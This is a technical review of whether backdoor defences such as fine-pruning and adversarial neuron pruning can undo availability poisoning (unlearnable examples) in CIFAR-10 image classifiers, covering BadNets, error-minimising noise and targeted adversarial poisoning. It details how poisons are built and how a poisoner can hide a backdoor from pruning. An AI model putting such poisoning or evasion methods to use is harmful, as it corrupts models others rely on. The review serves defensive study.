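# Backdoor defences against availability poisoning: whether they transfer and how much clean data they need

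## The two attacks and what the trainer has to work with

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data. Researchers classify attacks by the attacker's goal. In a backdoor attack, the trained model works normally until an input contains a hidden mark, called the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. In availability poisoning, the trained model fails on ordinary inputs, so the data are nearly worthless for training. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between "integrity" attacks, such as backdoors, and "availability" attacks.

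Some of the many backdoor defences can repair a trained model with only a few hundred clean images. Backdoor attacks and availability poisoning both give a network an easy false cue to learn in place of the images' real content, so a backdoor defence might also undo availability poisoning. Whether it does depends a good deal on how much of the data the attacker has altered and what the trainer still has that can be trusted.

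The literature names the two sides inconsistently. Papers on backdoors call the person who repairs the model the defender. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses that name for the person who alters the data, who in its scenario is protecting private photographs from scraping. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such protections, calls the data owner the "protector" and the trainer the "adversary". In this report, the poisoner is whoever alters the training data, for good reasons or bad, and the trainer is whoever trains or repairs the model and applies the defence.

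### Neurons, loss and a budget of 8/255

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as plane, bird and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Random guessing gets 10% right.

The classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, write the output of neuron $k$ in layer $l$ as

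$$h_k^{(l)} = \sigma\left(\mathbf{w}_k^{(l)\top}\mathbf{h}^{(l-1)} + b_k^{(l)}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{h}^{(l-1)}$ holds the previous layer's outputs, $\mathbf{w}$ the weights, $b$ the bias, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. ResNet-18, the usual test network, has about 11 million weights but by their count only 4,810 neurons.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows very large as the probability approaches zero. The training loss is the average of this value over the training set. An optimiser repeatedly computes the gradient (how the loss would change if each weight moved a little) and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. An image whose loss is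 already close to zero therefore has almost no influence on the weights, and one kind of availability poisoning exploits this.

A perturbation budget limits how far the poisoner may change an image. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which papers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the poisoner move each value up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. This is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and the norm is the size of its largest entry. The limit applies to each value separately, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, so a change too faint to see can still carry a strong pattern. Not every availability attack uses this kind of budget. *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of availability attacks and countermeasures, includes one that alters a single pixel per image.

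### A backdoor on CIFAR-10

BadNets is an early and widely copied backdoor design. In Wu and Wang's version, the poisoner stamps a 3-by-3 black-and-white checkerboard into the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images from the other nine classes and relabels those images "plane". On the full training set, this increases the plane class from 5,000 images to 7,250 and reduces each of the others to 4,750. After 200 passes through the data with ordinary training, the network classifies 93.73% of clean test images correctly and 99.97% of stamped ones as "plane".

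The two standard measures are clean accuracy, the share of unpoisoned test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the poisoner's target class. Wu and Wang exclude test images of planes, their target class, because counting them would inflate the attack success rate.

Write $T(x)$ for image $x$ with the trigger added, $t$ for the target class, and $\theta^*$ for the weights that come out of training on the poisoned set. The poisoner wants both parts of this sum to be small:

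$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^*}(x),y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y):\,y\neq t}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^*}(T(x)),t)\right].$$

A backdoor attack makes a model misclassify images that contain a trigger while still classifying clean images correctly. The accuracy on clean images hides the attack, because nobody would deploy a model that does badly on them. A BadNets poisoner picks the trigger pattern by hand, without solving an optimisation problem, and relies on the network to learn it.

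Wrong labels are easy to spot, so "clean-label" backdoors put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. The two that Wu and Wang test put it on 80% of that class, or 8% of the data if there are ten equal classes. Some attacks need fewer backdoor samples, such as the one in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), which fixes their share at 1%. That attack also needs camouflage samples, which keep the backdoor dormant until someone makes the model "unlearn" them.

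### Availability poisoning

The availability poisoner has a harder problem on paper. Qin and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both state it in essentially this form:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^*(\delta)}(x),y)\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le \tfrac{8}{255}.$$

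The second line describes ordinary training, in which the trainer finds the weights that minimise the loss on the perturbed images, whose labels $y_i$ are still correct. The poisoner chooses the perturbations so that those weights do as badly as possible on clean test images. The problem is called "bi-level" because one optimisation sits inside another. The loss on clean inputs, which this poisoner maximises, also appears in the backdoor poisoner's sum, but the backdoor poisoner wants it low.

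Nobody solves this problem exactly for a deep network, because the poisoner would have to rerun the whole training to learn how changing one pixel affects the test loss. Attacks use substitutes instead. The best known is the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues, who call the resulting images unlearnable examples.

Their idea is to drive the training loss to nearly zero in advance, so that the images have little left to teach. The poisoner looks for noise and weights that minimise the same loss together:

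$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f'_\theta(x+\delta),y)\right],$$

where $f'$ is a source network that the poisoner trains only for this purpose. For sample-wise noise, with a separate pattern for every image, the procedure on CIFAR-10 runs as follows.

1. Train the source network, a ResNet-18, for ten steps on the images with their current noise added.
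2. Hold the network fixed and go through the images. For each one, compute how the loss depends on the pixels and move every pixel value by a tenth of the budget in the direction that lowers the loss. Do this 20 times, clipping the total change to the budget each time: $x'_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\left(x'_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f'(x'_t),y))\right)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ the clipping.
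3. Measure the network's error on the perturbed images. If it is still 1% or more, go back to step 1.

Step 1 trains the network only in short bursts because, according to Huang and colleagues, effective noise requires limited optimisation of the weights. A well-trained network would presumably already recognise the images by their content, leaving little loss for the noise to reduce.

Class-wise noise uses a single pattern for all images of a class. The poisoner takes only one step per image, carrying the pattern over to the next image of the same class, and stops once the error falls below 10%. The poisoner can compute the patterns from a fifth of the training images and then add them to all the images. This takes about 10% of the time of a normal training run, compared with 60% for the sample-wise form.

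Adding sample-wise noise to every CIFAR-10 training image cuts a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%, and class-wise noise cuts it from 94.95% to 16.42%. The poisoner doesn't need to know the trainer's architecture, since sample-wise noise made with a ResNet-18 also leaves the larger ResNet-50 at 18.89% and VGG-11, an older design, at 29.00%. Qin and colleagues got 20.78% when they re-ran the sample-wise attack in their own code, and eight of the nine attacks in their benchmark left a normally trained ResNet-18 below 23%.

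None of the three steps uses the test loss, though. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Priors Backfire* that error-minimising noise is called a bi-level method but actually alternates between two minimisations. Huang and colleagues found by experiment that a low training loss produces a high test loss, but the objective does not guarantee it. The effect is much weaker when the trainer starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, instead of from random weights. In that setting, Li and colleagues measured 61.82% clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, against 84.10% for the same network on clean data. They also designed an attack for pretrained networks, which ties the noise to wrong classes, and it lowered accuracy to 14.40%. Error-minimising noise therefore reduces accuracy to near chance mainly when the network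 is trained from scratch, and pretraining helps the trainer only if the poisoner has not planned for it.

### What a cure has to achieve

The two worked examples differ on nearly every point that matters to a defence.

| | BadNets backdoor (Wu and Wang) | Sample-wise error-minimising noise (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images altered | 5% of those outside the target class | All |
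| Change to each image | A 3-by-3 patch in one corner | Up to 8 levels on every pixel value |
| Labels | Changed to "plane" | Kept |
| Clean accuracy after training | 93.73% | 19.93% |
| Attack success rate | 99.97% | Not defined: there is no trigger |
| The defence succeeds if | The attack success rate falls to near zero and clean accuracy holds | Clean accuracy climbs back towards 94.77% |

A backdoored network classifies clean images well but has also learned to respond to a trigger. A defence has to remove that response while doing little other damage, so the network's initial clean accuracy is roughly a ceiling. A network trained on error-minimising noise never properly learned to tell a bird from a truck, so a defence has to raise its clean accuracy rather than preserve it. A method that lowers the attack success rate by 99 points and clean accuracy by only two is excellent against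 BadNets, but those results don't show whether it can raise clean accuracy by 75 points.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, go further and call the damage from unlearnable data often "irrevocable", whereas a backdoor's effect disappears when the trigger is removed. They include this in a definition without experimental evidence, and it is too strong. Trainers who still have the poisoned images can process them and retrain, and several countermeasures in Qin and colleagues' benchmark recover most of the lost accuracy this way. The claim is more plausible when the trainer has only the finished network and not its training data, which is the situation Wu and Wang designed their repair for.

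The two attacks poison different shares of the data because they have different goals. A backdoor poisoner needs plenty of untouched images, because they teach the network the real task and keep clean accuracy high. An availability attack's effect fades quickly if part of the data stays clean. Yu and colleagues describe an older kind of availability attack that injected a small fraction of bad samples into a clean set, with no limit on how far each could depart from a normal image. Those samples were fairly easy to tell apart, and Huang and colleagues note that such attacks lowered the accuracy of deep networks only slightly. A defence that looks for an unusual minority of samples can find one in those older attacks, as it can in a backdoored set, but not when the poisoner has perturbed every image.

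A backdoor attack is designed to preserve accuracy on clean images, so a backdoored model passes an ordinary accuracy check. A model trained on error-minimising noise fails this check. It would get about four of twenty clean images right, while an unpoisoned model would get nineteen. The trainer needs clean images for the check because a validation set taken from the same scraped data carries the same kind of noise, and accuracy on it can look normal.

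### What each trainer holds

In Wu and Wang's setting, a user has downloaded a model from an untrustworthy third party or paid one to train it. The poisoner may have run the original training, and the user repairing the model never sees the training data. The user has only the network and a small clean set. In the main experiments, this set is 500 images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The experimenters drew them from a tenth of the training set that they had set aside before poisoning the rest, so the clean set matches the test distribution and its labels are correct. Other backdoor defences work during training, on the poisoned data, but repair after training with a few trusted samples is the standard setting for pruning and fine-tuning.

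The trainer's position is nearly the reverse in availability poisoning. Qin and colleagues define the task as finding a training algorithm that takes only the poisoned set and returns a model with low loss on clean data. Yu and colleagues let the trainer transform the images before training as usual, again with only the poisoned set. They dismiss two purification methods as impractical because these need a substantial amount of extra clean data. A trainer who wants to apply a repair like Wu and Wang's must therefore find clean images elsewhere, since neither formulation guarantees any trusted samples.

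The trainer has two advantages. She controls the training, so she can change the network, the loss or the images, and start again as often as she likes. She also acts after the image owner. Zhang and colleagues stress that the owner controls an image only until release, after which the trainer may compress, restore or otherwise process it, and the owner cannot adjust the noise in response.

Perturbing the whole dataset is also a stronger assumption than Huang and colleagues made for practical use, where the poisoner can alter only her own portion of the data. In a face-recognition test, they added noise to the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a training set. The resulting network recognised clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. A trainer in that position has plenty of clean data, but none of it shows the people whose photographs carry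 the noise, and she doesn't know who they are.

That experiment is also a reminder that poisoners are not always malicious. Most work on unlearnable examples presents them as a way for people to keep their pictures out of models they never agreed to, and Zhang and colleagues discuss them alongside pending lawsuits in which artists and publishers object to the scraping of their work. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that the same technique could serve anti-competitive or malicious ends. If a backdoor defence does restore the accuracy of a model trained on such data, it helps a company whose dataset has been sabotaged, but it also lets a face-recognition firm train on photographs whose owners had tried to prevent it.

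## What the two attacks share, and where the likeness ends

The idea that backdoor defences might undo availability poisoning rests on three claims: the planted cue predicts the label more easily than the image's real content does, the network learns the cue early in training and comes to rely on it, and removing the cue therefore restores the right behaviour.

Experiments support the claim about easy cues fairly well. The claim about early learning holds for only some availability poisons. The step about removal is the weakest, because a backdoored model fails when the cue is present, whereas an availability-poisoned model fails when it is absent.

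### Whether the cue is easier than the image

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in training but not on clean test data. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass around them and fail on a cow without grass. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether availability perturbations act as shortcuts. (This Yu is not the one who wrote on purification.) They took the perturbations from four published attacks without the images, gave each one its image's label, and trained a linear model on them. A linear model computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each class and picks the class with the highest sum, so it can learn only very simple patterns.

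The linear model fitted error-minimising noise with 100% accuracy. Its lowest accuracy on any noise was 91.5%, for one form of adversarial-example noise, the kind added to an image so that an already trained network misclassifies it. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the same kind of model reached only 49.9%, even on its training images. Each image has its own pattern of sample-wise noise, but a weighted sum of pixels is evidently enough to tell which class the pattern belongs to, although Huang and colleagues had written that such noise has no explicit correlation with the label.

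Yu, Zhang and colleagues then made simple noise from scratch to test whether it would poison a network. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew a random point near that corner for each image in the class. They enlarged each coordinate into an 8-by-8 patch of pixels, cropped the result to the size of the image, scaled it down and added it to the image. Generating the noise for CIFAR-10 takes under three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise, and the poisoner can do it without using a network or looking at the images. The noise cut a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.69% to 13.54%. The budget is slightly different from the usual one, limiting the root-mean-square change to 6 levels instead of the largest change to 8, but the drop is still large for noise made without optimisation.

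They conclude that linear separability is sufficient for an availability attack, but their own ablation contradicts this. When they left out the patches and used the random points directly as pixel values, accuracy stayed high under ordinary training with random crops and flips, although the noise was just as separable before those changes. To be useful to the poisoner, a cue must also survive whatever the trainer routinely does to the images.

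Fitting the noise alone is easier than finding it inside a photograph. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, worked out why a linear model can do that too, for the simplest kind of class-wise noise. Suppose each class $c$ has a random pattern $\mathbf{v}_c$ whose $d$ entries are all $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. Use the patterns themselves as the weights. The score for class $c$ on an image $\mathbf{x}$ of class $y$ is then

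$$\mathbf{v}_c\cdot(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{v}_y)=\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_y.$$

For the right class, the last term is $d\epsilon^2$, which for CIFAR-10 is $3{,}072\times(8/255)^2\approx 3.0$. For a wrong class, it is a sum of random signs that mostly cancel, typically about 0.05. The image's own contribution, $\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x}$, also consists of terms with random signs and has a typical size of at most 1.7. The noise is faint at each pixel, but its 3,072 contributions all point the same way. In the experiment, this linear model classified 49,963 of the 50,000 perturbed training images correctly. (Zhu, Yu and Gao also prove a theorem, but at CIFAR-10's size its lower bound on the probability of separability is far below zero, so the experiment is the real evidence.)

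Some poisons work without being easy to separate linearly. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe autoregressive noise, in which neighbouring pixels determine each pixel's value. It is less linearly separable than clean CIFAR-10 images, yet a ResNet-18 trained on it classifies only 17.41% of clean test images correctly. Zhu, Miao and colleagues also report poor separability for adversarial-example noise, which conflicts with the 91.5% to 100% that Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured. Neither paper resolves the disagreement.

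The results for small networks suggest that whether noise is easier to learn than image content depends partly on the architecture. In Zhu, Miao and colleagues' experiments, a two-layer network trained on images with adversarial-example noise scored 55.78% on clean test images, against 56.15% after clean training. The same noise reduced a ResNet-18 to 11.21%. Yet in Yu, Zhang and colleagues' tests, a two-layer network fitted this kind of noise almost perfectly when trained on the noise alone. So a cue can be simple in isolation but still hard for a small network to pick out of a photograph. For most published attacks, the architecture is a deep image network like ResNet-18.

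Zhu, Miao and colleagues also object that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable examples still classify over 30% of clean test images correctly, so a linear shortcut can't explain why deep networks fall to 10% accuracy. This objection is less persuasive, because a linear model gets only about half of CIFAR-10 right even on clean training images, so 30% is already a large loss.

### How early the network learns it

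Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on each of 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. For each version, they recorded the first epoch at which the training loss fell below 0.5 and the highest clean test accuracy during the run. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the correct label. They admit that the threshold is arbitrary, though the loss had reached it by epoch 10 for nearly 85% of the poisons.

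The sooner the loss fell, the lower the peak clean accuracy was. The final accuracy, which most papers report, did not predict the peak well.

| Poison | Peak clean accuracy | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four coloured squares, one arrangement per class | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 33.22% | 19.19% |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 33.77% | 32.83% |
| Adversarial examples, 250 optimisation steps | 57.30% | 8.15% |
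| Class-wise random noise | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| Adversarial examples, 10 optimisation steps | 83.43% | 61.84% |

The four coloured squares came from an attempt to design noise that a network would learn quickly, based on image networks' known bias towards local patches of colour. They had the lowest peak of all 25.

The row for 250-step adversarial examples fits poorly with the claim that networks adopt the cue early. After eight epochs, the network trained on them classified more than half of the clean test images correctly, so it had learned a good deal of real content before it came to rely on the cue. By the end of training it classified only 8% correctly. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) describes a similar pattern in a toy classifier with a single linear layer, whose weights first moved towards a good solution and then away from it.

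A trainer could use this by stopping early, but she would need clean images to know when to stop. Early stopping also does little against error-minimising noise, because accuracy peaks at only about 33%.

The experiment shows a correlation, which may have a common cause, since a strong cue would both lower the loss quickly and make the model learn less of the image content. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also didn't include backdoor triggers. Models probably learn triggers quickly too, because anti-backdoor learning, a defence that works during training, relies on a gap in loss between triggered and clean images. The speeds at which models learn triggers and unlearnable noise still need to be measured on the same scale.

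### Unlearnable noise as a trigger

If both attacks plant the same kind of cue, training on a dataset with class-wise unlearnable noise should create a backdoor for every class. Adding the "bird" pattern to a photograph of a truck should then make the network classify it as a bird. Huang and colleagues tested this in an appendix, in the most direct comparison of the two attacks.

They used three kinds of class-wise noise: random noise, their own error-minimising noise, and error-maximising noise, which raises a trained network's loss as an adversarial example does. For each kind, they trained six ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the training images perturbed. They then added the pattern for a randomly chosen wrong class to a clean test image and checked whether the network now chose that class.

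Error-maximising noise was a highly effective trigger, succeeding more than 75% of the time with only 20% of the training images perturbed. Random and error-minimising noise reached a similar success rate only when at least 80% of the training images were perturbed. Huang and colleagues conclude that neither is an effective trigger and that their method differs from a backdoor attack.

That conclusion holds at the poisoning rates that backdoors normally use, but unlearnable datasets usually carry noise on every image, and at that rate the patterns do work as triggers. In a separate experiment with class-wise error-minimising noise on 80% of the images, Huang and colleagues measured 87.23% clean accuracy. Taking the two results together, the network classifies most clean images correctly and mostly predicts the pattern's class when a pattern is present, which amounts to a mediocre backdoor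 with ten targets. When all the images carry noise, clean accuracy drops to 16.42%. "A backdoor for every class" is then a fair description of how the network responds to the patterns, but it is a misleading guide to repair, because a backdoored network also classifies clean images well and this one doesn't.

The labels probably explain much of the difference between the kinds of noise. In BadNets, a stamped truck is labelled "plane", so the network can lower its loss only if the stamp overrides the truck. Error-minimising noise is added to correctly labelled birds, and a network that has seen enough clean birds can classify the noisy ones by their content. Its training data include no images in which the pattern and the content disagree, which is the only kind of image in the trigger test.

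Error-maximising noise itself makes an image disagree with its label. It causes a trained network to classify a bird as something else while the label is still "bird", so a new network has to learn to give the noise more weight than the image's other features. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that high-error examples force the model to focus more on the noise, and they add that backdoor researchers have used adversarial perturbations to strengthen triggers. Their experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism, but the mechanism would also explain why BadNets can work with 5% of the images while unlearnable noise needs 80%.

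### When the cue is missing

A network trained on an unlearnable dataset learns to classify images by the added noise instead of their content. Zhu, Yu and Gao tested five poisons and found validation accuracies of at least 99.98% on poisoned images and between 10% and 15% on clean ones. They then added half of the full brightness range to every pixel value of the poisoned images, or subtracted it, which destroys most of the visible content. Accuracy stayed above 90%, although the noise was dozens of times smaller than the shift.

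A repair that works on a backdoored network may not work on an availability-poisoned one. If a repair deletes a backdoored network's response to its trigger, the network can classify a truck image carrying the trigger as a truck, because it has also learned what trucks look like. Deleting an availability-poisoned network's response to the noise doesn't by itself help it classify clean test images, because those images never contained the noise. Accuracy can rise only if the network has also learned useful features that the response to the noise was masking, and experiments on pruning and fine-tuning are needed to show whether it has. Retraining on processed images avoids this problem because training then pushes the network to learn the images' content.

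Poisoned photographs still contain content that a network can learn. Ye and colleagues trained networks on Taskonomy, a collection of photographs with labels for several tasks, after adding noise from existing unlearnable methods. The noise did little to impair tasks such as segmentation, which divides an image into regions. They take this as evidence that existing methods fall well short of true unlearnability, and they call the shortcut "just one of the factors" behind unlearnability. But the shortcut account predicts this result quite well. A pattern tied to a photograph's class should not help a network predict where the edge of a table runs, so the network must learn that from the image content.

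Mixing in clean images has a similar effect. Huang and colleagues got 86.85% clean accuracy with sample-wise error-minimising noise on 80% of CIFAR-10, slightly better than the 84.30% from training on the clean 20% alone. Yu, Zhang and colleagues got 85.2% with 90% of the images perturbed, compared with 82.6% from the clean 10% alone. The network learned little from the perturbed images but could still learn from the clean ones. When the noise covered only the bird class, the network misclassified clean birds and did well on the other nine classes.

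### The mutual-information account

Zhu, Miao and colleagues propose a different explanation, in a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference. They split a network into a feature extractor $g$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer that turns those numbers into a class. Write $X$ for a clean image and $X'$ for its perturbed version. The quantity of interest is the mutual information between their features,

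$$I(g(X),g(X'))=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(g(X),g(X'))}{p(g(X))\,p(g(X'))}\right],$$

where the numerator is the joint probability density and the denominator is what it would be if the two were independent. It is zero when the features of the perturbed image reveal nothing about those of the clean one. Zhu, Miao and colleagues argue that effective unlearnable examples work by lowering it.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for features with many dimensions, so the estimates come from histograms of the features projected down to one dimension. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.7122 with clean data, 0.6747 with harmless random noise and 0.6400 with error-minimising noise. Across the attacks, larger drops in mutual information went with larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Both drops were bigger in deeper networks. In a linear model, the features are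 the pixels, and perturbations limited to 8/255 can't change those much.

The correlation between mutual information and accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The ten kinds of noise it covers include two at opposite ends of the table: random noise, which isn't an effective poison, and the paper's own new attack, which was built to lower mutual information. For the other eight, the rank correlation is 0.57. Error-minimising noise also differs from random noise by only 0.035 in mutual information but by 70 points in accuracy.

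Better evidence comes from deliberately changing the mutual information. Adding a penalty on it while generating error-minimising noise lowered clean accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. The paper's new attack reduces the mutual information indirectly. An upper bound on it provably shrinks as the features within a class bunch together, assuming the poisoned features of each class are close to a Gaussian distribution. The noise is therefore optimised to make the features of all images in a class point in nearly the same direction while keeping the classes apart. This attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%, which is chance level.

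None of this rules out shortcuts. A network that relies only on the noise will give every bird nearly the same features whatever the photograph shows, and those features will carry little information about the clean image. A successful shortcut could therefore be the cause of the low mutual information. The result still matters for pruning defences against backdoors, which assume that a fairly small set of neurons carries the response to the trigger and that the rest of the network is sound. If availability poisoning degrades the features as a whole, there may be no such set to remove.

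### What a backdoor defence would look for

Several families of backdoor defence depend on traces that an unlearnable dataset may not leave. One family tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a single small pattern that sends images of any class to the same target. Class-wise noise is such a pattern, and the trigger experiment suggests that the search could work on a fully perturbed dataset. Sample-wise noise has no single pattern to recover. According to Yu, Zhang and colleagues, this is partly deliberate, because if related images shared the same noise, a trainer with one leaked original could subtract that noise from all of them. The near-perfect linear fits mean that the patterns within a class have something in common, so a search might still find a direction that works like a trigger. This is speculation, and a defence would have to find the direction without access to the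 noise.

Correct labels also defeat defences that look for labels at odds with the image, though clean-label backdoors do so too.

The lack of a clean majority matters more because many training-time defences rank images by how fast the network learns them or how unusual their features are, then treat one end of the ranking as suspect. When every image carries noise, the images at both ends are poisoned.

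### Attacks that teach the wrong class

Error-minimising noise fits the picture of an empty cue, a pattern with no meaning beyond its link to a label. Targeted adversarial poisoning, or TAP, is harder to describe this way. Fowl and colleagues introduced it in 2021. The poisoner takes a network $f$ already trained on clean data and chooses, for each image, noise that makes $f$ see a particular wrong class $y'$:

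$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),y'),\qquad y'\neq y.$$

The image keeps its correct label $y$. An image labelled "bird" might now contain faint features that a trained network associates with trucks. A new network trained on many such images could learn that truck features mean "bird" and would then misclassify clean images of trucks.

The accuracy figures fit this account. Yu, Zhang and colleagues report 6.25% accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial-example poison, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got 8.15% with their own version. Both figures are below chance, and with 10,000 test images the gap is too large to be random variation. An empty cue would probably leave the network guessing on clean images, with accuracy close to chance.

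Features that fool a trained network aren't enough by themselves to make an effective poison, though. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made adversarial examples by shifting colours and bending shapes as well as changing pixels. Four networks misclassified 91% of these on average, but a ResNet-18 trained on them still reached 80% accuracy on clean images.

Ye and colleagues looked for the difference in the networks' weights. For each layer, they searched for the small weight change that altered the training loss the most, and counted the layer's parameters as learnable if the loss changed by more than a threshold taken from clean training. Their "unlearnable distance" is the number of learnable parameters in the poisoned network divided by the number in a clean one, averaged over training. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scored 0.187 with error-minimising noise, as most of its parameters soon stopped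 being learnable. With TAP it scored 1.639, which means that on average it had more learnable parameters than in clean training, and Ye and colleagues describe the network as continuously learning "erroneous features".

The contrast doesn't hold everywhere. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, five of the six attacks tested scored above 1, including the one-pixel shortcut, a cue with almost no content. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, error-minimising noise scored 1.573. The published score for TAP there is 0.584, but it appears to use ResNet-18's clean count as the divisor. Dividing by the transformer's own count gives 1.69, so the two attacks look much alike on that network.

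If TAP does work by attaching real features to wrong labels, it poses a different problem for a repair method. The network would contain neurons that respond to trucks, and the fault would lie in how later layers use them. A defence that deletes whatever responds to the poison might then delete features the trainer needs.

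## How adversarial neuron pruning removes a backdoor

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) repairs a backdoored network by deleting a few percent of its neurons. The trainer needs the network and a small set of clean data, but doesn't have to know the trigger. The method builds on the older idea that a backdoor occupies neurons the network hardly uses for ordinary images.

### Fine-pruning

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found neurons in backdoored networks that were dormant (their output was zero) on clean inputs and became active only when the trigger appeared. Their explanation is that a network has more capacity than its task requires, and the backdoor uses some of the excess.

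This suggests a simple defence. The trainer runs clean images through the network and records each neuron's average output. She then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on the clean images falls below a limit she has set. Liu and colleagues did this only in the last convolutional layer. Such a layer slides small filters across the image, and removing a "neuron" there means removing a whole filter. (Counting by filters is also how ResNet-18 comes to have only 4,810 neurons.)

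The first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. Pruning then removes the neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. When pruning reaches neurons the model uses to classify clean images, clean accuracy drops and the trainer stops. She has no trigger to test with, so she can measure only clean accuracy, not the attack success rate.

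Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoors. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person, a spoken-digit recogniser misclassified recordings containing a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector misclassified signs with a Post-it note on them. Pruning until clean accuracy had dropped by about 4% reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The backdoors weakened only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed.

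A poisoner who controls the training and expects this defence can get around it. The poisoner trains a clean network, removes its dormant neurons, and retrains the rest on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to share neurons with the ordinary task. The poisoner then restores the removed neurons and lowers their biases to keep them dormant. Pruning this network removes these neurons first. On the face-recognition network, the backdoor survived until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

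Fine-tuning, which continues training on clean images with a small learning rate, has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't change backdoor neurons that are dormant on every clean image. A neuron's weights receive a gradient only if some training input activates it. After fine-tuning alone, the speech attack still had a success rate of 43.5% and the traffic-sign attack 92.1%. Fine-tuning should do better against a poisoner who plans for pruning by moving the backdoor into neurons that clean images activate. It did better on traffic signs, where the success rate was 41.9%, but worse on speech, where it was 52%.

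Fine-pruning prunes the network and then fine-tunes it. It reduced the speech attack's success rate to 2% for the standard version and 0% for the version built to resist pruning. The corresponding rates for the traffic-sign attack were 29% and 37%. Clean accuracy never dropped by more than 0.2 points.

However, low average activity is only a rule of thumb for finding backdoor neurons, and it fails on some attacks. When Wu and Wang ran fine-pruning with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, one backdoor attack still succeeded 65.39% of the time. Their own method replaces the rule with an optimisation that tests how much damage each neuron could do.

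### Perturbing neurons instead of images

Wu and Wang raise a network's loss much as an adversarial example does, but by changing the neurons instead of the image. They multiply all of a neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$. If $a$ is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs and $b$ is its bias, the output becomes

$$\sigma\left((1+\delta)\,a+(1+\xi)\,b\right).$$

Every $\delta$ and $\xi$ must stay between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The defence uses a budget of $\epsilon=0.4$, so a neuron's weights can shrink to 60% of their size or grow to 140%. Because all its weights change by the same factor, the neuron still responds to the same pattern, and only the strength of the response and the point at which it starts can change.

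The most harmful perturbation is the one that solves

$$\max_{|\delta_k|,\,|\xi_k|\le\epsilon}\ L(\mathbf{1}+\boldsymbol\delta,\ \mathbf{1}+\boldsymbol\xi),$$

where $L(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{t})$ is the average loss on the clean set when each neuron $k$ has its weights multiplied by $s_k$ and its bias by $t_k$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones.

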